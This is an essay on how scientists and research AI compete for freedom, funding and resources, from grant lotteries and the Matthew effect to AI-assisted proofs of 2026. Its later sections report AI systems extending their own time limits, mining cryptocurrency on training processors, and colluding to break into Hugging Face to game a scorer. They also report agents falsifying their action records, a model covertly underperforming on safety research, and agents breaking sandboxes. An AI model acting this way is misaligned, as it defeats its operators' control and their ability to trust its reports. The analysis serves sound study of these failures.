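*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents looked for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour, receive a score and post the result on a forum for the other four to read.

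The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes. If the model gets 40% on a test before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed 30 of the 60 missing points, or half the gap. Each problem had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero. They rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They used a final test, which the agents never saw, to check that the improvement was real.

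The agents made progress on all ten problems. For seven of them, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety and were each given up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to reach that result.

Anthropic's summary of the study reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the researchers. These figures exaggerate the agents' lead because the 20% is an average over six people's proposals, whereas the 85% is an average of the agents' best results, each picked from many attempts. When Anthropic compared the best from each side, the agents' method did 20% better. The researchers also had to submit their ideas without seeing a score or trying again, which is why Chen and colleagues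 say they don't regard the study as a direct comparison.

Repeated attempts can make up for a lot of bad judgement. If one idea in ten works, a researcher who can make 150 independent attempts is almost certain to find one that does, while a researcher whose ideas work twice as often but who gets only one attempt will fail four times out of five. Agents in an earlier Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, could also make many attempts. They looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. Anthropic reports that after 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the gap between their starting point and the performance of a model trained on the correct answers.

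Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of freedom more directly. They gave the agents a researcher's idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own starting point in another 30. The two sets of runs did about equally well. This supports the view that knowledge gained during the work matters more than advice given beforehand, at least when an experiment takes half an hour. The result is weaker evidence against human advice than it seems, because agents that began with a human idea could abandon it after a fair trial, and all the agents had read the same survey of human research. In single runs on sycophancy, removing the survey lowered the score by nearly nine percentage points, and removing the forum lowered it by about six. The forum result fits Polanyi's idea of mutual adjustment, though one run can't establish much.

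The evidence gives less support to his belief in the value of many independent approaches. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique, and runs that explored more widely didn't get better scores. When Chen and colleagues required new methods to be more original, the results on the scored tests were as good or better. In a separate audit, the more original method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

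The agents were free to choose their methods throughout. But people had chosen the ten problems, built the tests and decided what would count as success, so even the 30 unguided runs were not self-directed. A monitor also found and excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because agents had resubmitted the same model to get a better score by chance.

### Judgement without a score

A researcher who chooses her own problems usually has to decide which of them deserves a year's work before she has any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make this kind of judgement by asking them which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers had already scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test used only the 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. The best model, Anthropic's Fable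 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert and 50% for random guessing.

With only 92 pairs, the model's 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. This score is clearly below the human figure but hard to distinguish from guessing.

The human scores are not a perfect standard either. The experts disagree with one another nearly a quarter of the time, so they must sometimes be wrong, and a model with better judgement would lose marks for disagreeing with their mistakes. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

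*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing AI proposals with the research that scientists went on to do. Six models read the literature available in 2025 in four research areas and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with papers that people published in those areas in 2026. The models identified the subjects and general methods that people took up, but rarely the specific approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in likelihood of success.

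Experts gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that resembled no human paper. The evidence so far suggests that most of these were worse ideas, though they may have been overlooked opportunities. Resemblance to human papers is still a poor measure of originality, and the best proposal in the collection might be one that no human thought of.

Together, the two lines of research support giving AI wide freedom of method where experiments are quick and people trust the score, but they give little support to self-direction. When an agent can test 150 ideas in two days, neither its own taste nor a human adviser's makes much difference, because the results soon correct both. When a single test takes a year, or nobody can agree on what success would look like, choosing a problem depends on judgement, and the models' judgement still trails the experts'. Polanyi argued that decisions should go to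 whoever is most competent to make them, which for now would mean that people choose the problems in most of science.

The experts could be wrong about the strangest proposals, as the NIH's reviewers were about Capecchi's. He needed four years to prove them wrong about that one idea. An operator can check the experts' judgement more easily than the NIH could. Where an experiment takes half an hour on one processor, the operator could run a random sample of the ideas that the experts rejected and count how many work.

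## How laboratories compete for grants, instruments and influence

Capecchi could ignore his reviewers because he already had the grant. When it ran out he needed another, and he won it with data that the first had paid for. Most laboratory heads depend on the same cycle. Good results earn the trust of other scientists, which brings in the money and staff to produce more results, and a laboratory that can't keep this going usually closes.

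### The cycle of credit

The philosopher Bruno Latour spent two years in the 1970s observing a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute. *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979) describes the scientists' work there as a cycle of converting one kind of credit into another. Money buys an instrument, the instrument produces data, and the data support an argument that becomes a paper. If other scientists believe the paper, its author can more easily get a better post, a collaborator or the next grant.

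*Laboratory Life* uses "credit" to mean mainly credibility, the likelihood that others will believe and rely on a scientist's work. Prizes and citations matter less. The scientists Latour observed had little idea how often anyone cited them, but they noticed whether people phoned, invited them to meetings and used their results. In 1974, for example, researchers in another field isolated a hormone that suppresses glucagon. Doctors studying diabetes took it up at once because glucagon, which raises blood sugar, had been obscuring the effects of insulin in their experiments. They used the hormone because it worked, and any honour they paid its discoverers was incidental.

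Latour and Woolgar stress that the cycle works the same way whatever a scientist's motives. One scientist may want to relieve suffering and another to get tenure, but both need money to get data, which they then need to get more money. Their evidence comes from a single well-funded laboratory, though this part of their account seems likely to hold in any experimental science.

Competition can also change a field without changing anyone's motives. Suppose a fifth of its laboratories are keen fundraisers, and each of these trains twice as many future laboratory heads as each of the others. If students pick up their supervisors' habits, the ratio of keen fundraisers to the rest doubles each generation, rising from 1:4 to 4:1 after four generations, when keen fundraisers run four fifths of the laboratories. Instrumental convergence gives a reason why scientists with very different goals would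 all want money, and selection also makes those who don't pursue it rare.

### The price of a proposal

In 2012, more than 13,000 heads of American research projects answered a survey about their time on government-funded work. They reported spending 42% of that time on administration, including 15.4% on grant applications, according to Chemistry World's *Survey finds principal investigators’ time taken up by grant writing*. The response rate was 26%, according to National Academies slides on the survey, and people who resent paperwork may have been more likely to reply.

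In a British study, *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members for four schemes at two public funders. They estimate that applying for and awarding grants costs 13% of the grants' value, and that applicants bear 89% of this cost. For every £1 million awarded, applicants would therefore spend time worth about £116,000. Only 11% of the people approached took part, but a 2006 study of the British research councils also found 13%, and an Australian study that counted only applicants' time found 14%.

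Much of the work scientists put into grant proposals does little for them. Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, surveyed 195 American astronomers and psychologists and found that a proposal took its lead scientist 116 hours on average. Scientists who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to have it funded, but those who submitted more proposals received more funding. It therefore makes sense for each scientist to apply often. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. If all scientists submit twice as many proposals to a funder with a fixed budget, they do twice the work for the same total funding.

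Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, analyse the waste in grant competitions with the economic theory of contests, in which competitors cannot recover the effort they put into their bids, whether or not they win. In a simplified version, ten scientists have projects each worth a different whole number from 1 to 10, and each scientist will give up as much other research as the grant is worth to her. A strong proposal is easier to write for a better project, so an equally strong proposal takes half as much work for a project worth 10 as for one worth 5.

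Suppose scientists with projects worth 10, 9, 8 and so on compete for a single grant. To win, the scientist with the best project has to write a proposal that the runner-up would not find worthwhile to match, because doing so would mean giving up other research worth 9. The winner gives up nine tenths as much, or 8.1, so science gains a project worth 10 and loses 8.1 in other research. With five grants, the winners only have to discourage the scientist whose project is worth 5. Together they give up about 16 for projects worth 40, so each grant adds nearly 5 to science on average, instead of 1.9.

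Suppose again that there is one grant, but it also brings a promotion worth 3 to the winner and nothing to science. The runner-up would give up 12 to get the grant, which forces the winner to give up 10.8. She still comes out ahead, because the project and the promotion together are worth 13 to her, but science loses more than it gains.

Gross and Bergstrom show that a partial lottery would avoid much of the waste. If the funder drew one winner at random from the five best projects, each of those scientists would have a one-in-five chance and would put in a fifth of the effort. The average winning project would be worth 8 instead of 10, yet science would again gain nearly 5. A German funding programme offers some practical support. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* links the programme's use of a lottery before peer review to lower estimated costs.

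The model is more useful for explaining the waste than for measuring it, because its parameters don't come from data. The British figure of 13% suggests that real competitions are much less wasteful than the model's worst cases, although the figure values hours at what universities pay for them, while the model counts the research those hours would have produced. Reviewers' mistakes also reduce the waste, since a leading scientist has less reason to polish a proposal if the panel can't tell very good from excellent. One of the model's predictions has held up in practice. When Australia's main medical funder halved the length of its application in 2014, researchers, who were still competing with one another, spent more time on their proposals than before.

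### Just above the line

In science, credit and funding tend to go to people who already have them. The sociologist Robert Merton named this the Matthew effect in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. The effect is hard to measure because a scientist who keeps winning grants may be better than her rivals.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, tested whether winning one grant helps scientists win more, using records from the main Dutch programme for young scientists. The programme ranked applicants for a €250,000 early-career grant and funded everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off had almost identical scores, so luck largely decided which of them won. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much money from later grants as those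 just below, a difference of about €180,000.

| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Later won one | 26% | 10% |
| Had become full professors by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

The first grant had no visible effect on how much the winners published or how often others cited them, so better research probably doesn't explain their later success. Bol and colleagues suggest that reviewers treated the first grant as a sign of quality, though it may also have given winners time to write better proposals.

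Many of the losers also stopped competing. Among those who applied for the mid-career grant, about 44% of earlier winners succeeded, compared with 25% of earlier losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of all losers would have won instead of 10%. By this estimate, discouragement accounts for nearly a third of the gap between the two groups' overall success rates. A funder could reduce that discouragement simply by telling people how close they had come.

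The Dutch gap is probably larger than most, because young scientists there depend heavily on one programme. Even so, a small difference in luck can grow for eight years without anyone intending it. Concentrating money this way may not even produce more science. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) found that Canadian researchers with large grants had less impact per dollar than those with small ones.

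### Cyclotrons, a cancelled collider and hours on a telescope

In January 1931 the physicist Ernest Lawrence and his student Stanley Livingston, at Berkeley, ran the first successful cyclotron, a device about eleven centimetres across that used a magnet to whirl particles round at increasing speed. Lawrence wanted higher energies, which required bigger magnets and more money. By 1939 he had a Nobel Prize and a machine with a 60-inch magnet, and in 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation promised more than $1 million towards a 184-inch machine.

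Lawrence was as gifted at raising money as at building machines. He offered donors radioactive materials for medicine and neutron beams for treating cancer. In 1935 he told the physicist Niels Bohr that the medical work helped to pay for everything else, because money for medicine was easier to get. Robert Stone, the doctor who ran the neutron trials, concluded in 1948 that the severe late damage to patients outweighed the few good results.

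The fundraising also paid for important discoveries, including carbon-14 and plutonium. But Lawrence's group was so busy improving its machines that it missed others. In 1934 Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie announced from Paris that they had made ordinary elements radioactive. The Berkeley cyclotron had been doing this for some time, but the physicists had wired their radiation counter to the same switch as the cyclotron, so the counter shut off whenever the beam did. A group with less money and less machinery to maintain might have noticed the radioactivity.

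In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned ring 87 kilometres in circumference under the Texas countryside, after the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. As its estimated cost climbed from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion, opponents came to include other physicists, among them the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson, who told Congress that the money would do more good elsewhere. The collider's supporters had lobbied hard for it and complained bitterly when it was cancelled. Some lost their careers in the field, and many went to work on the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. This is good evidence that outside control of a budget can stop even a powerful scientific community. It is weaker evidence about the physicists' self-restraint, since they could not have built the collider without Congress.

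Astronomers often request several times as many hours as a large telescope has available. Established groups have an advantage if the committees that allocate them trust familiar names. In 2018 the institute that runs the Hubble Space Telescope's science programme began hiding applicants' names from reviewers. Proposals led by men had usually done better until then, but in the first anonymous round 8.7% of those led by women succeeded, compared with 8.0% of those led by men. There were so few awards that one or two decisions could have reversed the difference. Anonymity is a simple way to weaken the Matthew effect, though it can't help a group that lacks the staff to prepare a competitive proposal.

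### When a star scientist dies

A leading scientist can keep influence over a field without controlling any money or instruments. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared the small fields in which each had worked with similar fields whose leading scientists survived.

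After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the field than expected from the comparison, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, newcomers had made up for the collaborators' decline. Most of them came from other fields and drew on a different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that star scientists had kept rivals out by sitting on grant panels and editing journals. The prospect of challenging a star seems to have deterred outsiders by itself, most of all when the star was especially accomplished. But after a star died, fewer newcomers arrived where the star's allies held positions from which they could restrict access to funding or journals.

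These results suggest that influence can keep scientists out of a field even when nobody abuses it. A young scientist who avoids a famous person's field may be making a sensible career choice, and the famous person may never know. The results don't show that science was better off without the stars, because the counts leave out the stars' own papers and so omit what each field lost directly.

### How rewards for output spread poor methods

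The cycle of credit depends on scientists judging each other's results correctly. If they mostly count papers, laboratories that publish quickly will prosper whether or not their findings are true. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models this process on a computer with 100 laboratories, none of which cheats.

Each laboratory tests hypotheses, of which only one in ten is true. It can publish a new finding only if the test comes out positive. Careful work takes longer but produces fewer false positives, according to this formula:

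false positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

W is the chance of detecting a true effect, and e is the laboratory's effort, on a scale from 1 to 100. The laboratories start with W at 0.8 and e at 75, which gives a false positive rate of 0.8/16, or 5%. If effort falls to 1, the rate rises to 0.8/1.2, or about 67%.

In 1,000 tests, the careful laboratory detects 80 of the 100 true hypotheses and wrongly supports 45 of the 900 false ones. It can publish 125 findings, of which 36% are wrong. The careless laboratory also detects 80 true hypotheses but wrongly supports 600 false ones, so it can publish 680 findings, of which 88% are wrong. Because it also works faster, it publishes almost nine times as much as the careful laboratory over the same period.

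In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories earn their scores mainly by publishing. At each step an old laboratory closes, and a high-scoring one founds another that copies its methods with small random changes. Effort gradually collapses across the population, although every scientist is honest and none decides to cut corners. In a second version, laboratories also check one another's findings, and a laboratory whose finding fails to replicate loses 100 times what the original paper earned. Even when half of all studies are replications, this slows the decline but doesn't stop it, because some careless laboratories always escape the penalty.

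Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error. In the corrected version, when laboratories could choose how often to replicate, nearly all of them did replications for a while because these were easy to publish. They did the replications carelessly too, and effort still collapsed.

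Some evidence suggests that real science resembles the model. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power (the chance that a study detects a real effect) in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was only 24%, and it had not improved despite decades of complaints. But the decline in the model is inevitable only under the model's rules, which never allow a laboratory to publish a new negative result. Some fields have changed their rules. Human geneticists, for example, adopted far stricter statistical thresholds and pooled their data to meet them after many reported links between single genes and diseases failed to hold up. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* finds that publishing negative results and reforming how funders choose among applicants can slow or prevent the spread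 of poor methods.

### What restrains laboratories

Laboratories have exaggerated, hoarded and sometimes cheated, but they have rarely used force or theft to take what a funder refused them. The institutions that ration money and instruments have mostly contained the competition, but with measurable harms in hours spent, careers lost and unreliable papers.

The outer restraints in this table depend on a scientist's circumstances, and the inner ones on her motives.

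| Restraint | Inner or outer | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Limited hours | Outer | Good: time spent on applications comes out of research, though a rich laboratory can hire help |
| Reliance on colleagues | Outer | Moderate: mostly case studies and whistleblowers |
| Reputation | Both | Moderate: after a retraction, other scientists cite the author's earlier papers less |
| Rival laboratories | Outer | Mixed: they expose important errors but check few ordinary papers |
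| Budgets set by others | Outer | Strong: Congress stopped the collider |
| Law | Outer | Limited: prosecutions are rare, so their deterrent effect is hard to measure |
| Retirement and death | Outer | Good for deaths in the life sciences, less direct for retirement |
| Merton's norms | Inner, with outside enforcement | Suggestive: mainly from surveys |

Rivals restrained Lawrence at the height of his success. In 1933 he announced that deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, broke apart in his cyclotron and released energy. Physicists in Cambridge and Washington could not confirm this and traced the effect to contamination of his targets. Lawrence admitted the mistake the next year. Rivals checked his claim because it was too important to ignore, but most papers never get such attention. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that other researchers try to replicate less than 1% of work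 in psychology.

Eric Poehlman, who studied ageing and obesity at the University of Vermont, falsified data in papers and grant applications for years without his reviewers noticing. Walter DeNino, a young research assistant, saw that the numbers had changed and reported him. In 2006 a judge sentenced Poehlman to a year and a day in prison. A laboratory head needs other people to run the experiments, and any of them may object.

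In 1942 Merton described the inner restraints on scientists as four norms they learn during training. They should judge claims without regard to who makes them, share their findings, put knowledge above personal gain, and subject every claim to organised scepticism. Latour and Woolgar saw little need for such norms to explain what scientists do, because scientists who need reliable results have a selfish reason to read and test one another's work. Merton himself didn't think scientists were unusually virtuous, and believed fraud was rare largely because they police one another closely.

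Surveys suggest that the norms influence how scientists behave, but less than scientists would like. In 2007 Melissa Anderson and colleagues reported on a survey of more than 3,000 American scientists. Most endorsed norms like Merton's, but fewer said they followed them, and most thought their colleagues followed them even less.

The best evidence for inner restraint is that scientists could probably invent data far more often than they do. Daniele Fanelli pooled surveys in 2009 and found that about 2% of scientists admitted having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once, while up to a third admitted lesser faults, such as dropping inconvenient data points on a gut feeling. The true rate of fraud is surely higher, but detection is so unlikely for an ordinary paper that fear of being caught can hardly be the only reason most scientists don't commit it. Conscience seems to protect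 science fairly well against outright fraud, which nearly every scientist recognises as wrong. It does much less against the careless habits in Smaldino and McElreath's model, because a scientist who learned them from a respected supervisor may see nothing wrong with them.

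## What research AI has done with freedom and resources

No AI system has competed for grants and telescope time over a career, as human scientists do, but since 2024 developers have recorded several cases in which a system went beyond what it was given or asked to do. The faults in these cases differ, though news reports tend to group them together as "rogue AI". A system that takes more processors than its operator allotted is seeking resources. One that gets a high score without doing the work is gaming the measure of success. One that works on something else, or deliberately does the assigned work badly, is departing from its assigned aim.

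Human scientists do all of this too, and it does not always harm science. Capecchi departed from his assigned aim, and his reviewers were later glad he had. These behaviors also need different remedies. A spending limit restrains a system that tries to acquire more processors, but does little about one that has learned to fool its examiner.

### Longer time limits and borrowed processors

The first well-known case involved the original version of The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in August 2024. Its developers reported several unexpected behaviors. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until someone stepped in. It also once saved its progress at every step, which filled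 nearly a terabyte of storage. Some commentators called this a small-scale example of instrumental convergence, since the system had tried to get more time, storage and copies of itself to write a paper.

Critics offered a more mundane explanation. The system's job was to edit experiment code, and nothing had told it to treat the time limit differently from any other line. It wasn't running in a sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted programs), so it hadn't broken out of one. Its instructions also said that "we will run the command" to start the experiment after each edit, which the system could easily have taken to mean that its own code should run the command. One critic compared it to a junior engineer who makes a failing test pass by loosening it.

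The critics' account fits the evidence better, but it is only partly comforting. A system that misunderstands its instructions can use up a shared machine's resources as thoroughly as one that deliberately seeks them.

A case from the Chinese technology company Alibaba is harder to explain as a misreading. *Let It Flow*, a paper posted at the end of 2025, describes how the company's researchers built ROME, a model that carries out long tasks on a computer. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. During training, the company's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the researchers' servers, and they first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred over several runs, and their timing matched episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The model had opened a connection to an outside computer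 and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, though it had not been prompted to do either.

Cryptocurrency is money, so ROME comes closer to what Omohundro predicted than The AI Scientist does. The researchers called the behaviour an instrumental side effect of training a model to use tools, but they gave the episode only a few paragraphs and didn't establish what the mining was for. It would have been instrumental in Bostrom's sense only if the proceeds could have helped the model with its tasks, and the paper describes no attempt to spend them. The model may have been trying out whatever actions were available. Either way, the operator lost the use of processors it was paying for, and found out because of a firewall installed for other reasons.

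### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that had started out trying to cheat on a test went on to seek access they had no right to. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. It meant each agent to work alone, and had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks. Many agents, most of them with impossible tasks, began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Over five days they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

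OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to pass them on tasks they couldn't do. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the intrusion was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in because they expected it to help the others and were generally inclined to help their peers.

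At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful falsifications. Where the investigators could identify a reason, it was to deceive the scorer rather than a person. This distinction is of limited use to operators because they rely on the same records.

The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had communicated in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July, so the intrusion had precedents.

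Most of the tens of thousands of agents took no part in the attack, but this is weak evidence of restraint because most never joined the exchange of messages. Of the 533 agents active in the exchange during the attack, more than 90% quickly took part.

The agents cooperated much as the helpers do in Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle. One agent tried to direct the others and complained of "too many duplicate efforts", but it issued only about a tenth of the assignments. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores so that the others could learn from the results. Scientists competing for the same grant are rarely this generous, although an agent with an impossible task had little to lose.

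Mutual adjustment evidently works for bad purposes too. Like Polanyi's scientists, the agents had a shared standard, but they judged a trick by whether it would get past the scorer.

Törnberg treats the incident as a failure of institutions. He argues that groups develop informal rules underneath the official ones, so correcting each model separately won't be enough. He wants experiments in which matched populations of agents work under different rules. The incident supports him in one respect, since the official rule was isolation and the agents soon stopped following it. But a simpler remedy was to check that every task was possible, which would have left far fewer agents with a reason to cheat.

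### Refusing openly and failing quietly

In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then tested it on matched coding tasks, and it completed about 16% of the graded items when they were presented as capabilities research, which aims to make models more able, and about 10% when they were presented as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

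Doing this departed from the assigned aim without gaining the model any resources or a higher score. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, might also trouble a person, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases.

Scientists have refused requests openly. In 1947 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published a letter declining to send one of his wartime papers to a researcher at an aircraft company, because he didn't want to help anyone build guided missiles. Since the company knew that he had refused and why, it could argue with him or ask someone else, and readers could judge his reasons.

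The case of Werner Heisenberg, a leader of Germany's wartime uranium research, is much less clear. Some writers have suggested that he held the work back on purpose, but most historians doubt it and think he misunderstood what a bomb would require. If he did hold it back, he did so quietly enough that people were still arguing about it decades later, and his employers had no chance to respond.

An operator who sees GPT-6 Astra fail at a task is in a similar position, since the model failed at most tasks of both kinds. If the operator compared 100 independent items of each kind and found 16 successes against 10, chance could easily explain the difference. With 1,000 of each, a gap of 160 to 100 would be about four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance, but few operators would think to run the comparison. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

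OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but couldn't identify the exact cause, so nobody knows whether anything like a conscience contributed to it. If so, that complicates the hope that decent values will make research AI behave well, because a system that has scruples but doesn't usually state them can be harder to supervise than one that has none.

### Fewer breaches in later models

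Developers have made progress in keeping AI systems within their permissions. Anthropic placed several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used login details or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026).

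That is a large improvement between models released within the same year, and it counts against the idea that capable agents will inevitably take whatever they can reach. But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases. As with the scientist and the shared instrument, the low rates are therefore good evidence of how these models behave when they think someone may be watching, but weaker evidence of their motives.

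### What people gave the systems behind the proofs of 2026

AI systems also did some of the best mathematics of 2026, with no reports that they took anything their operators hadn't given them. The conditions varied a good deal:

| Work | Who chose the problem | Who chose the approach | Reported resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, first attempt (August) | An Anthropic employee | Claude | About 60 subagents, 31 million output tokens |
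| Fermat's Last Theorem, computer-checked proof (August) | An Anthropic team | Claude, with occasional comments on priorities | A team of agents for eleven days |
| Navier–Stokes equations (September) | OpenAI | The agents | About 10,000 agents, 130 billion output tokens |
| Riemann hypothesis, proof (November) | A mathematician at Anthropic | The mathematician, then increasingly Claude | Not disclosed |

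Claude had the most freedom, at the lowest cost, in its August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematics to it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating its subagents. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers all lie on one line. Claude couldn't prove this, but it raised the proportion of those zeros proven to lie on the line.

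Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* follows one of the subagents through three and a half hours of this work. The coordinating Claude had told the subagent to develop a particular idea. The subagent found that the idea did not lead to a result, then used the same mathematical object in a way its brief had not suggested. It made no network calls. Defenders of freedom of method would want researchers to use it this way, departing from the suggested route while keeping to the purpose.

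The other August project had a fixed target. Mathematicians had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and the team wanted a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. Anthropic reports that people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

In September, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI started the effort after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The agents took 88 hours. OpenAI says it kept its monitoring and isolation in place throughout.

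OpenAI used 300 billion output tokens (the chunks of text a model produces) on all the problems it tried. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that these would cost $15 million at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost about $6.5 million and Claude's August attempt about $1,550. These figures are only rough guides because both companies used unreleased models. Still, people at OpenAI decided to spend on that scale because of a rumour about rivals, a motive that would have been familiar to Lawrence.

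### The Riemann proof and Minsky's machine

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the developers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct.

Alpöge directed much of the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account, which includes a timeline of advances from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge decided to combine two ideas that already worked together in a much simpler setting, and he found the right place to try them. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. For example, the argument uses a chain of transformations, and Claude proposed making its length the square root of the range of numbers under study,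 so a range of a million would need a chain of a thousand.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says more cautiously that the proof seems to have needed its guide's expertise, unlike other recent results. OpenAI released 377 of those results in October, and most came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), *No. 035*, which summarizes Quanta's reporting. Nobody has published a comparable unguided attempt with the November model, so Marcus's claim remains untested.

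It is not known how much computing power the proof took. In *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), Grey Enlightenment complains that Alpöge didn't discuss this, and points out that his employer has enormous resources.

In Minsky's thought experiment, a machine consumes the Earth in pursuit of this same proof. In Bostrom's version, which Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, it converts the solar system into computers. The real proof evidently needed far less, and it shows that a system can help reach a goal this difficult while people keep control of the budget. But Minsky was worried about a machine that still lacked a proof and could get more computers by taking them. Claude found what it needed with the computers people supplied, so the November proof doesn't show what it would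 have done if those had not been enough.

Failures are more revealing here. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in August and came back with a smaller result. The OpenAI agents with impossible tasks tried to deceive the scorer, and then broke into another company. The models were different, and the OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test, which gave them the tools for an intrusion. Success was also measured differently, since a smaller result had some value to Sumner, while the agents' automated scorer would only pass or fail them.

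The Riemann proof also had to pass an automatic check, but one that is exceptionally hard to fool. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the code proved the correct statement and ran the proof through several independent checkers. The easiest way to pass such a check is to produce a valid proof. The proof would run to about 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical writing (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), so no one could have checked it by reading. Few sciences have a comparable check, and biologists, for example, can't use a program to prove that a drug trial's result is true.

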